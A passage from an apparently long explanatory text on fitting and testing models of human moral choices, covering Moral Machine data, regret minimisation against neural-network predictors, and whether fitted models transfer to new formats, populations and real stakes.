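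When every set needed seven tokens, ranking the sets by fraction complete gave the same order as ranking them by tokens still missing. The researchers then ran a version in which the sets needed four, six and eight tokens. Someone with two of four tokens and six of eight is two tokens short of both sets, but has finished half of one and three quarters of the other. When fitted to the new choices, the forward-looking model and the mixed one favoured the shortest set more often than people did. The momentum model did not, but it failed to predict that people would avoid the six-token set when the differences in difficulty were small.

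### Response times and other traces

If two models predict the same choices on every possible question, only another kind of data, such as response times, can distinguish them. Logistic regression makes no prediction about response times, but the simplest drift-diffusion model predicts that a comparison with a score difference of 3 will take about 60% as long to decide as one with no difference, not counting the time for reading and pressing a button.

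That model also predicts that when a person answers the same question differently on different occasions, the usual and unusual answers take equally long on average. The kidney data seem to contradict this. Boerstler and colleagues, who collected the choices that Cousins and colleagues modelled, found that the unusual answers were slower. A drift-diffusion model can fit this result if the drift varies between occasions, but the added flexibility also makes it easier to fit other patterns.

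Researchers can also record which features people look at, for example by having participants click to reveal each one. When only one of two patients has dependants, someone who decides such cases on dependants alone can stop after two clicks, while someone who weighs every feature has to reveal them all. Stopping early doesn't prove that someone is following a rule, because a tired person may do the same.

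Response times do not always distinguish models that predict the same choices. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that one drift-diffusion model fitted both the choices and the response times in a moral task and a perceptual one. But patterns of brain activity differed between the tasks, so the same equations can describe decisions that the brain carries out in different ways.

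### When the process can be ignored

If two models predict the same choices, it may not matter for some uses which one describes the person's thinking. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for something like an online recommender system. The same could be true of a kidney exchange that uses a model only to break ties as the public would. If a weighted sum and a threshold model pick the same patient in every tie, switching between them changes nothing for the patients, and the simpler model is easier to check.

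This argument requires the models to agree case by case, which equal accuracy does not guarantee. Two models that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on as many as 20% of choices. When there are only a few features, a developer can measure the disagreement by running both models on every possible pair of patients. Study One's four features allow 81 patients and 3,240 pairs, which a computer can check in moments. The argument also requires the system to face only cases within the set the developer checked. A weighted sum and a threshold model that agree about patients with up to two dependants may disagree about a patient with five.

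Cousins and colleagues think prediction is not enough in medicine or sentencing, where people expect a decision to come with reasons. A patient passed over for a kidney might be told that the other patient was favoured for having a second dependant, or that dependants made no difference because both patients had some. If the person whose choices were modelled used a threshold, the first explanation misdescribes their reasoning, even when the system makes the same choice they would. It would still accurately describe how a system using a weighted sum reached its decision.

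If a developer finds pairs on which two well-fitting models disagree, they can ask the people whose choices the system is supposed to follow what they would choose in each pair. Until those people answer, the system could leave such cases to a human.

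## What a well-fitting model of the Moral Machine data missed

Comparing two models can also show what the simpler one has left out. Researchers did this with choices from the Moral Machine, the website of crash dilemmas whose data Noothigattu and colleagues used in their proposal for driverless cars. The simpler model, with 22 weights, predicted about three quarters of the choices correctly. In some dilemmas, though, it predicted that most people would let the car hit a human, when most had chosen to sacrifice an animal instead.

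### Forty million choices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and a visitor to the website chooses which of two groups it will kill. Each group has one to five characters drawn from 20 kinds, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is fully random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts, such as young against old or humans against pets. The website also randomises which group the car will hit if it stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

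Awad and colleagues summarise the answers as averages. For example, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. Such an average can't show whether a feature matters only in some dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compares language models with people on nine of these averages, so a language model could match all nine and still reverse the human verdict in particular dilemmas.

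There are about 26 million possible structured dilemmas, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice. Researchers can't check whether a person gives the same answer when shown the same dilemma again, so they have to estimate the noise ceiling from how much different people agree.

### Adding up the characters

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15,226,477 choices in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They started with three models, all using the logistic choice rule. In the utilitarian model, each kind of character has a utility u, and the value of saving a side depends on the number n of each kind:

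value of a side = u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u₂₀n₂₀

The deontological model ignores who the characters are and applies two principles:

value of a side = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂

Here f₁ is 1 if saving the side requires the car to swerve, f₂ is 1 if the side's pedestrians are crossing illegally, and each is 0 otherwise. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ act as penalties. The hybrid model adds the two formulas, which gives it 22 weights.

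For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same descriptions of the dilemmas. The network could combine the features in any way that improved its predictions. They fitted every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The last model in the table is the hybrid after four rounds of the revisions described below.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | AIC per choice |
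|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 1.303 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 1.161 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 1.052 |
| Final readable model | 76.8% | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.999 |

The reported upper bound of 80.4% on accuracy comes from a table that predicts the majority choice for each dilemma. The bound is too high because the table is built from the same answers it predicts. If three people answer a dilemma on which opinion is evenly split, the table will be right 75% of the time on average, though no model could average more than 50% on new answers. Some of the gap between the network and the bound may therefore be impossible to close.

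### Verdicts that came out backwards

The hybrid model's accuracy was 75.6%, only 1.2 points below the network's, and a researcher looking at accuracy alone might have stopped there. But the hybrid model made large errors in some of the dilemmas where it disagreed most with the network. In one dilemma with 2,541 answers, it predicted that 70% of people would kill one side, but only 30% did. In another, it predicted 64%, and the true figure was 20%.

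In these dilemmas, the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. Most people chose to swerve. In the hybrid model, both penalties counted against the human, and together they outweighed the human's higher utility. Suppose a human is worth 0.6 more than a dog and the two penalties add up to 1.4. The human's side then scores 0.8 less than the dog's, so the model predicts that 69% of people will let the car hit the human.

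If people care about illegal crossing when choosing between two humans but largely disregard it when the alternative is an animal, no single penalty for it can be right for every dilemma. The fitted penalty is a compromise, and its predictions fail where the two kinds of dilemma differ most.

Such a mistake barely changes a model's accuracy. Predicting the minority's choice in the dilemma with 2,541 answers results in about 1,000 fewer correct predictions, which lowers accuracy across the 15.2 million choices by 0.007 percentage points. A hundred such reversals would lower it by less than one point.

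### Comparing with a predictor instead of the data

Researchers usually look for a model's mistakes through residual analysis, listing the cases where its predictions are furthest from what people did and looking for a pattern. In a large dataset, the top of that list may be mostly noise. Suppose a model is exactly right that 30% of people will choose to kill a certain side in each of 10,000 dilemmas. If 100 people answer each one, the largest gap between prediction and data will still be around 18 points by chance.

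Agrawal and colleagues propose scientific regret minimisation, which compares the simple model with a strong predictor instead of with the raw data. The "regret" is over errors that a model could have avoided. Let f be the true share of people who would kill a given side, g the simple model's prediction, and y the observed share, which is f plus random error with variance σ². Then, on average across dilemmas:

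(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the model's real error, and the second is noise. If the researcher replaces the data with the network's prediction h, the average becomes:

(h − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(h − f) + (h − f)²

According to Agrawal and colleagues, the second comparison is the better guide to the model's real errors when the last two terms add up to less than σ². The network's own error, h − f, shrinks as its training data grow, so the condition should hold when the dataset is large enough.

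The condition isn't quite sufficient. If the network made the same predictions as the simple model, (h − g)² would be zero and the inequality would hold, but comparing the two would reveal none of the simple model's errors. The argument works when the network's errors are unrelated to the simple model's, because the middle term then averages to zero and the network's errors only have to be smaller than the noise in the data.

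Nobody knows f for real people, so researchers can't check the condition directly. Agrawal and colleagues treated it as met once the network predicted better than the simple models, which happened only in the larger samples. In the second kidney study, the neural network predicted worse than a weighted sum, so it would have been a poor guide.

### The dilemma with 649 answers

The largest gap between the hybrid model and the data shows how a raw residual can mislead. In that dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The hybrid model predicted that 11.5% would, and the network predicted 16.8%.

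Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 similar dilemmas, each with at least 50 answers, equal numbers of humans and animals, and no crossing signal. In every one, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. A researcher who trusted the raw residual would have tried to explain a preference for cats and dogs that doesn't appear in any of these similar dilemmas.

Chance cannot explain the figure either. If the true share were 17%, the standard error with 649 independent answers would be 1.5 points. Repeated submissions or a recording fault are more plausible explanations, although Agrawal and colleagues describe the data only as noisy. Another dilemma has 1,124 identical answers, although the network predicted a 44–56 split. The equations assume random error and don't describe faults like these, but the network helps to expose them because it learns from many similar dilemmas.

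The network also corrects exaggerated residuals. The second-largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which an old woman and a pregnant woman were crossing illegally, opposite a dog and a cat. The hybrid model predicted that 59% of people would choose to kill the women, and 5% did. The network predicted 26%, and the actual share in 12 similar dilemmas ranged from 15% to 36%. The hybrid model was wrong about which side most people would spare, but its real error was probably closer to 33 points, its gap from the network's prediction, than to the raw 54.

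### When the complexity penalty disappears

The AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter, but with this much data the penalty was too small to guard against adding rules to fix every mistake. Agrawal and colleagues report the AIC per choice. Spread over 15.2 million choices, the penalty for 3,000 extra parameters is about 0.0004 per choice, or 0.002 if spread over only the held-out fifth. The network's AIC was 0.053 lower than the hybrid's, so the penalty hardly affected the comparison. With 300 choices, it would have been 20 per choice, far more than any improvement in prediction could offset.

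With millions of answers, the AIC is almost purely a measure of fit, so adding a parameter can improve it even when the effect is too small to matter. The BIC's penalty per parameter is about eight times as large here, but still very small. Statistical significance is no better a filter, because even trivial effects are significant in a dataset this large.

Automatic feature selection also did poorly. Agrawal and colleagues gave another model 1,562 features, made up of the hybrid's features and their two- and three-way combinations, and repeatedly removed those whose weights might be zero. With the remaining 181 features, the model predicted 75.8% of choices. Those features could not express a rule such as "save the humans if one side has only humans and the other only animals", because the rule depends on all 20 kinds of character at once.

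### Turning errors into rules

The researchers made more progress by examining the dilemmas on which the hybrid model and the network disagreed most. They saw signs of a rule favouring humans over animals in one group of these dilemmas, and of a rule favouring the young over the old in another. The website's designers had deliberately varied both contrasts, along with four others, and the researchers added all six to the hybrid model. The first revision therefore drew on the experiment's design as well as on the disagreements.

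Accuracy rose to 76.0%. Later rounds added rules for groups such as doctors and pregnant women, and let each rule depend on the crossing signal and the direction of the car. After four rounds the readable model matched the network on accuracy and AIC, and the researchers stopped. The last published list of disagreements still includes a dilemma in which the model predicted that 56% of respondents would choose to kill one side, but 27% did.

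Many of the final model's roughly 210 weights have no meaning on their own, though anyone can read them. In dilemmas between humans and animals, the human side gets 1.034 points, plus 0.828 if the car is heading for it. The animal side gets −0.207 if the car is heading for it. Raising the first and third weights by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5 changes no prediction, because the car is always heading for one side or the other. The data determine only certain sums of these weights, and the 1.034 itself depends on the fitting method, so a developer would be wrong to read it as the value people place on being human.

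*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. It uses Centaur, a language model trained on human choices from 160 psychology experiments, as the predictor, so researchers don't need to collect a huge new dataset. Another language model receives the simple model's code and the choices that the simple model predicts much worse than Centaur does, and rewrites the code. In a task where people judged products from experts' ratings, the best rewritten model had a slightly better AIC than Centaur after five rounds (71.7 against 72.5, where lower is better), though the average was 80.7.

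The method has not yet been tested on moral choices, and its predictor may be unreliable for unfamiliar ones. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data. The models scored similarly for new participants in familiar experiments, but their scores varied widely on 18 new experiments. Oh and Gobet conclude that such a model's estimate of the noise ceiling can be trusted only for the kinds of experiment in its training data.

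### Three follow-up experiments

A long search through a dataset can turn up patterns that exist only in that dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore ran three experiments to test three of the patterns they had found. They preregistered their predictions (recorded them before collecting new data) and recruited 2,086 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each of whom answered dilemmas for all three experiments.

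The first experiment tested whether people favor humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. Participants chose between saving a dog and saving a man, who was either a criminal, homeless, old or ordinary. They saved the criminal less often than the other men in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, though most still saved him over the dog. When the car was heading for a criminal who was crossing legally, 65% saved him, compared with 50% on the Moral Machine. The experiment therefore reproduced the direction of the effect better than the exact rates.

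The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. On the Moral Machine, when the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally and could swerve into an old woman, 66% saved the girl. When a woman was added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the rule but not an adult. The researchers predicted such a difference in the four comparisons where the young side was crossing illegally, and none in the other eight.

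Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, but the one for girls with the car heading towards them was not (p = 0.152). One of the eight comparisons that should have shown no difference did show one, for boys crossing legally (p = 0.013). The illegal-crossing differences were only 5 to 8 points, about half as large as on the Moral Machine, so the experiment had less power than planned. The supplementary table lists these differences in the opposite direction from the text, probably because its column headings are swapped. If the headings are correct, the results contradict the hypothesis.

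All eight predictions in the third experiment held. When there is no crossing signal, people seem to give the benefit of the doubt to those they would rather save. They saved a woman in the car's path 55% of the time, close to the 50% average of their rates for legal and illegal crossing. They saved a man in the car's path 14% of the time, well below the corresponding average of 25%. The same pattern appeared with large people and athletes.

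### Can the model reproduce the pattern?

Adding a woman to both sides also tests the hybrid model more decisively than measuring its accuracy does. The model adds her utility to both scores, so it cancels out and the prediction cannot change, whatever the weights. But the real share fell by 13 points, with a margin of error under 2. This is enough to reject the hybrid model as an account of these choices, even if no better model is available.

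In 2017, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argued that researchers should make this kind of check routinely. They distinguish a model's ability to predict choices from its ability to generate a behavioural pattern. To test the second, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose a pattern on which the candidate models should differ, and simulate them to make sure that they do.
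2. Collect the data and confirm that the pattern is there.
3. Fit each model, then simulate new choices from its best-fitting parameters.
4. Reject any model whose simulated choices lack the pattern, however good its score.

A model can predict choices well but fail to reproduce them in simulation. In Palminteri and colleagues' example, a simulated learner chooses between two symbols, one of which pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 15 trials the payoffs switch, and the learner gradually changes its choices. A model that repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability fits these choices better than one that stays after a win and switches after a loss. During fitting, the repetition model receives the learner's actual last choice on every trial, so its predictions follow the learner through the switch. When it runs on its own, it has no information about payoffs, so it cannot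 reproduce the change.

The Moral Machine models avoid that problem because they don't use earlier choices, and their predicted probabilities show what simulated people would do. The hybrid model would produce a majority for killing the human in dilemmas where real people favoured saving the human. The final model can reproduce the effect of the added woman because it has separate weights for dilemmas in which both sides include an adult. But the researchers added those weights after seeing the pattern in the data. Reproducing a pattern not used to build the model would be stronger evidence.

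A more recent model of the same data has not been tested this way. The small network in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* learned from a different selection of choices, and its developers studied which characters affect its verdicts. They also built a weighted sum from the network's own comparisons between characters, and it agreed with the network on 92% of scenarios. Always choosing the more common verdict would have matched the weighted sum on 78%. Examining the 8% where the network and the weighted sum disagreed might reveal missing rules, but the developers don't report what those scenarios have in common.

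### Errors that both models share

Regret minimisation can reveal only what the stronger predictor has learned. Agrawal and colleagues fitted both models to answers from people who had chosen to visit the website. According to Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* for the original study, 27% of the 586,000 visitors with usable demographic information were women. If these visitors are harsher on criminals than the wider public, both models' predictions will be too, and comparing the models will neither show this nor settle whether a car should learn such a prejudice.

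The models also share the website's simplifications: every character's age and occupation are known, and every death is certain. The held-out dilemmas came from the same website as the rest, and the follow-up experiments used its design tool, so none of these tests measures how well the model would predict other kinds of choices.

In *Life and death decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked people about the same contrasts as the Moral Machine. When participants had to favour men or women, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% chose to treat both groups equally when they had that option. The wording made some difference, since equal treatment was 16 to 27 points less common on half of the questions in a second study that phrased them differently. The Moral Machine never offered that answer, so neither the readable model nor the network could have learned that people preferred it.

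## Predicting choices under new conditions

Testing a model on a random share of the data, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the Moral Machine dilemmas, can reveal overfitting. But it does not test whether the model can predict choices that differ in kind from the ones used to fit it (out-of-distribution prediction).

Suppose question x makes up a share p(x) of a survey, f(x) is the true share of people who would pick the first option, and g(x) is the model's prediction. On a large held-out sample, the model's average squared error is:

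Σ p(x) × (f(x) − g(x))² + noise

If a question never comes up in the survey, p(x) is zero, and the model can be wrong about it without any effect on its held-out score. Say the patients in a kidney survey would all gain between 5 and 15 years of life, and a participant gives each year up to 15 a weight of 0.1 and any further years no weight. A weighted sum fits this participant perfectly on every held-out question. But if one patient would gain 30 years and another 15, it predicts that the participant will pick the first patient 82% of the time, when the participant is indifferent between them.

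In this example the questions change. The answers can change too, because people may respond differently to the same question in another setting. A developer who plans to use a kidney model outside the survey might face any of these changes:

| Change | Choices used for fitting | Choices to predict |
|---|---|---|
| New range | Patients with up to two dependants | Patients with five |
| New combinations | Patients with more dependants also gain more years | The two features favour different patients |
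| New format | Picking one of two patients | Rating one patient at a time |
| New people | Online volunteers | Transplant patients and their families |
| Real stakes | Fictional patients | An actual kidney |

The first two rows change the questions, and the other three may change how people answer them.

### Fitting in one design and predicting another

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, set out a test for such cases. Their generalisation criterion works as follows:

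1. Divide the experimental conditions into two different designs. The first must allow precise estimates of the parameters, and the second must include conditions on which the candidate models disagree.
2. Fit each model to the choices from the first design.
3. Check the standard errors of the parameters, and go back to step 1 if they are too large.
4. Freeze the parameters and compute each model's predictions for the second design. If the predictions hardly differ, go back to step 1.
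5. Measure how far each model's predictions are from the choices people made in the second design.
6. Prefer the model with the smallest error.

Cross-validation adds little once a sample is large. The data used to fit a model and the held-out data then contain nearly the same proportions of each choice, so whichever model fits the first set better will almost certainly predict the second better too. The hybrid Moral Machine model had only 22 weights and millions of choices to fit, so it was bound to do about as well on held-out dilemmas as on the ones used to fit it.

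Busemeyer and Wang demonstrated their method on simulated choices between two risky actions, each of which brings a gain or a loss depending on events. They fitted three models to 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs, then used them to predict choices in 12 conditions with large payoffs. In the model that generated the data, people find two actions harder to tell apart when the difference between their payoffs varies a lot from one event to the other. Only one of the three fitted models included this principle, but it wrongly treated every extra dollar as equally valuable. The table gives each model's misfit relative to the true model, where lower is better.

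| Model | Small and medium payoffs (AIC) | Large payoffs, parameters frozen (G²) |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, principle missing | 841 | 6,420 |
| Six parameters, principle missing | 45 | 74,216 |
| Two parameters, principle included | 177 | 272 |

The six-parameter model's curves were fitted to the smaller payoffs and predicted choices badly when extended to larger ones. A researcher relying on the AIC would have picked this model. The simulation shows that the method can find a sound principle in a partly mistaken model. It isn't evidence that real people follow the principle, because the researchers built it into the simulated data.

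The method assumes that parameters keep their values from one design to the next. When a prediction fails, either the model has the wrong form or the person weighs things differently in the new setting. Refitting the model in the new setting can mislead us about which is true. For the participant who stops caring about extra years after 15, a weighted sum fitted to gains of 5 to 15 years gives a weight of 0.1 per year, and one fitted to gains of 15 to 30 years gives a weight of zero. Each fits its own range perfectly, so the participant's values appear to have changed, even though the participant followed a single rule throughout. Fitting both ranges together would expose the mistake.

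Some models cannot be tested this way. For example, Freedman and colleagues' model gives a strength to each of eight fictional patients, so it makes no prediction for a ninth, whereas a model with weights on age and health does.

Psychologists have applied the criterion to individuals. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* tested eight models on two gambling tasks, using each participant's parameters from one task to predict the same person's choices in the other. A moral version might estimate a person's weights from their choices about who should get a kidney, then use those weights to predict whom they would give a ventilator. Pike and colleagues found weak links between tasks, which suggests that such predictions could easily fail.

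### Thirteen thousand gambles

Some of the most detailed measurements of transfer come from choices between gambles for money. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes CPC18, a laboratory dataset in which 926 people, mostly students in Israel, made 694,500 choices across 270 problems. CPC18 includes an earlier dataset, CPC15, with 446 people and 150 problems.

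That was too little data for machine learning on its own. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that a range of common algorithms, given only the payoffs and probabilities, all did worse on CPC15 than a psychological model called BEAST. BEAST simulates thousands of people, each of whom combines a gamble's average payoff with a few imagined outcomes.

Joshua Peterson, who had also worked on the Moral Machine analysis, and four colleagues then used a much larger dataset, choices13k. It covers more than 13,000 problems and 14,711 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In 2021 they reported that their most flexible neural network predicted the participants' choices better than any theory people had proposed. The result raised hopes that machine learning could do some of the work of writing theories.

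Another research team later tested whether networks trained on one dataset could predict the other. To avoid overfitting CPC15, they first trained a network on BEAST's predictions for a large set of artificial gambles, then trained it further on the laboratory choices. The network predicts what share of people will choose a given gamble. Its mean squared error was 0.0053 on held-out laboratory problems from CPC15 and 0.0277 on held-out online problems from choices13k. The square roots give typical errors of about 7 and 17 percentage points, respectively.

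Transfer in the other direction was also poor. Networks trained on choices13k had far more data to learn from, but they predicted the laboratory choices less accurately than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) whose inputs included features from psychological theory. Every model did best on data from the same source as its training data.

The two datasets have few gambles in common, so the team compared the networks' predictions to find where people's behaviour differed. The predictions diverged most when one gamble was clearly better than the other. The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance, where one gamble has at least as good a chance of paying any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. For instance, a 90% chance of $10 dominates an 80% chance of $10. In nearly all such problems, people in the laboratory chose the dominating gamble 84% to 100%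 of the time. Online, the range was 62% to 97%, and networks trained on the online data learned to avoid extreme predictions.

The team suspected that the online participants chose more carelessly than the laboratory participants. They added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions, estimating the amounts from choices13k. In this model, about 28% of people guess at random. For the rest, the log-odds of each choice shrink to 62% of their laboratory value, which is the same as lowering the noise sensitivity β in a logistic model. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, the noise lowers the predicted share online to 76%. A share of 60% falls only to 55%, so the noise changes the prediction most when one option is clearly better.

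Adding noise reduced the network's error on the choices13k training problems from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half of the gap between it and a network trained on choices13k. The noisy network predicted those choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them. But the comparison was uneven, because the noisy network had two parameters fitted to the new dataset and the other models had none. Busemeyer and Wang allow new parameters in the second design only if every model gets the same number. A fairer comparison would have given BEAST and the other models the same two noise parameters.

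It is also uncertain whether 28% of the online participants guessed, because the team had only the share of people choosing each gamble. Online participants also had less practice, since they made ten choices per problem while laboratory participants made 25. Whatever the reason for the difference, a developer who trained an AI system to match choices13k would teach it to pick plainly worse gambles more often than laboratory participants do.

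Noise is an obvious possible explanation when a moral model transfers poorly, because it pulls every choice rate towards 50%. The smaller effects of crossing illegally in Agrawal and colleagues' follow-up experiments are consistent with this. But participants there also saved a criminal crossing legally more often than visitors to the Moral Machine did, and noise cannot explain that difference because the website's rate was already 50%. The two groups probably differed in what they valued or in how they understood the dilemma.

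### Economic models and black boxes

Many economists expect a model with an explicit theory behind it to transfer better than a flexible algorithm. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using gambles with two possible outcomes. They predicted each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum a person finds just as attractive as the gamble. Their data came from different groups of participants, so they could fit a model on some groups and test it on another.

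Raw errors are hard to compare between groups, because some people are less predictable than others. Andrews and colleagues therefore used a ratio:

normalised transfer error = error in the new group after fitting elsewhere / lowest error of any candidate fitted to the new group itself

A value of 1 means that the model does as well as the best model fitted to the new group's own data. This standard is slightly too demanding, because the denominator comes from the same data used for fitting and benefits from any overfitting. But the denominator is the same for every model, so it doesn't favour any of them.

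Within a single group, the flexible algorithms (a random forest and kernel regression) predicted slightly better than the economic models in most cases, but they were less reliable across groups. The middle 90% of normalised errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, which adjusts probabilities and treats losses differently from gains, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest sometimes transferred just as well, but its largest errors were much larger. Andrews and colleagues prove that a range built this way will contain the error for a new group at least 81% of the time, if the new group resembles a random draw from the same kinds of groups.

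Most of the difference came from the gambles rather than the people. When the researchers kept only groups that had faced the same gambles, the ranges for all the methods were nearly identical. If the same is true of moral choices, a neural network fitted to Moral Machine data might predict new people's answers to familiar dilemmas about as well as a readable model does, but it would be riskier to use on new kinds of dilemma.

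A theory transfers well only if its assumptions hold beyond the original data. A random forest predicts by averaging the cases it was trained on, so its predictions level off outside their range. After training on patients who would gain 5 to 15 years, it would treat a gain of 30 years much like a gain of 15. That is right for the participant who gives no weight to years beyond 15, but wrong for someone who values every year equally. The weighted sum counts every added year equally, so it is wrong about the first person. The original survey could not show which model will be wrong, so a developer has to ask participants about longer gains.

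### The same dilemma in another format

Changing how a question is asked can reverse people's moral judgments, not just make them noisier. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save only a few. Participants judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated each action on its own, but better when they judged the two side by side.

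This reversal appeared whether the two kinds of judgment came from different people or from the same people. Across six studies with 719 participants, the researchers found two further reversals involving a matching task, in which people supply a number that would make two options equal. For example, they might say how many lives the direct killing would have to save to be as acceptable as the indirect one. More participants favoured the direct killing when matching than when choosing between the actions or rating them.

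A model that gives each action one fixed score can't reproduce these results. If the indirect killing has the higher score, people should both rate it higher and choose it when the two actions are compared. The modeller could add a separate weight on lives saved for each format, but those weights wouldn't predict results in a format nobody had tried. One possible explanation is that people find it hard to say how good it is to save a certain number of lives until they have another number to compare it with.

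The researchers were looking for reversals in moral choices like those already known from consumer choices, so their studies show that such reversals happen, but not how common they are. Any reversal is a problem when choices are used as a training target, because the developer has to decide which format's answer to use. Adding an option to treat people equally, as Bigman and Gray did, raises the same question.

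Chatbot developers often have annotators compare two replies, but a user normally reads only one. A developer could check whether this matters by having annotators rate replies one at a time and testing whether a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks the replies in the same order. Studies of sacrificial dilemmas can't predict the result, because the dilemmas are too different from chatbot replies.

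### When the harm seems real

People who answer a survey know that nobody will die because of what they say. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether such answers predict what people do when they believe an animal may suffer. Students first rated the options in ten hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory that had two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock.

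Another 83 students only read a description of this situation, and 66% of them said they would press the button to spare the five mice. In the laboratory, 84% pressed it. A model fitted to the hypothetical answers would therefore have underestimated the share of people who pressed the button by 18 percentage points.

The researchers also tested whether the earlier ratings predicted each person's decision. In the hypothetical version, the odds of redirecting the shock were 2.14 times as high for each extra point of support for sacrifice on the five-point scale. In the laboratory they were 1.35 times as high, which was not statistically significant. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour.

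That conclusion was stronger than the evidence. The published statistics for the laboratory group imply a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 from the hypothetical group. The psychologists Evans and Brandt tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it was not significant. In a reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said the study was too small for the comparison, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The groups also differed in timing. The hypothetical group answered the mouse question right after the ten dilemmas, while the laboratory group waited at least a week, and answers given close together may agree more for that reason alone.

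The students were also not fully convinced that the shocks were real. Afterwards, they estimated on average a 55% chance that no mouse would be shocked. Excluding the 12 who said they had been certain of this did not change the results, and most students reported considerable discomfort, so they probably took the choice seriously.

Other experiments had already used real consequences. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cited their own earlier work, which included decisions about donated meals for children. *What we say and what we do* (2012) describes a study in which participants could harm another person for money and were more willing to do so when the money and the harm were real. In both this study and the mouse study, people accepted causing harm more readily when the situation seemed real, but for very different reasons. A developer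 therefore can't assume that one correction will make hypothetical answers match real choices.

### Shocks for people, and payoffs on the tracks

Later studies have found some connection between hypothetical and real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two experiments in which 794 participants could let two people receive painful electric shocks or redirect the shock to a third person. This time the shocks were real. According to the abstract, answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did, but Bostyn, who worked on the research, calls the link very modest in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

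Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Their first decision did not predict what they would do the second time. A model that scores only the options in front of a person would predict the same choice both times. To predict the switches, it would need a record of who had already been hurt. The lack of such a record could also matter in a kidney exchange, where a system makes one allocation after another. People who favour younger patients in a single comparison might object if older patients lost out every time, but a survey of unconnected pairs can't show this.

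*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used money instead of pain. Participants saw a picture of a trolley heading for bags that each held another participant's $1 bonus, and could divert it onto a side track with a different number of bags. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had always minimised deaths then were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise losses in every scenario where the numbers differed.

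It is impressive that any link lasted this long, but some of those scenarios had no money on one of the tracks, so the better choice involved no sacrifice. With money on both tracks, the difference shrank to 7 points and narrowly missed significance on a one-sided test. The stakes were also very small, and only people still active on the recruitment platform could take part. According to Dickinson, efforts to recreate sacrificial dilemmas with mice, including a 2025 replication of the original study, have had mixed results.

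All these studies test whether people who lean one way in imagined dilemmas also lean that way in real ones, which is an easier test than the generalisation criterion. To predict the real choices, the researchers estimated a new relationship from those same choices, instead of fitting a model to the hypothetical answers and keeping its parameters fixed. Even a strong correlation would not show whether a model with fixed parameters predicts the right proportion of people pressing the button.

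### Setting a pass mark

Before testing a model in a new setting, a developer needs to decide what counts as success. A moral model should at least beat the best of several simple rules, such as always predicting the more common choice or always favouring the patient who would gain the most years. High accuracy alone is not enough. In the mouse experiment, predicting "redirect the shock" for everyone would have been right 84% of the time without using any information about the students.

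The upper standard is the same model refitted to choices from the new setting and tested on other choices from there. Together, the two standards show how much of the achievable improvement survives the transfer:

share retained = (accuracy of frozen model − accuracy of simple rule) / (accuracy of refitted model − accuracy of simple rule)

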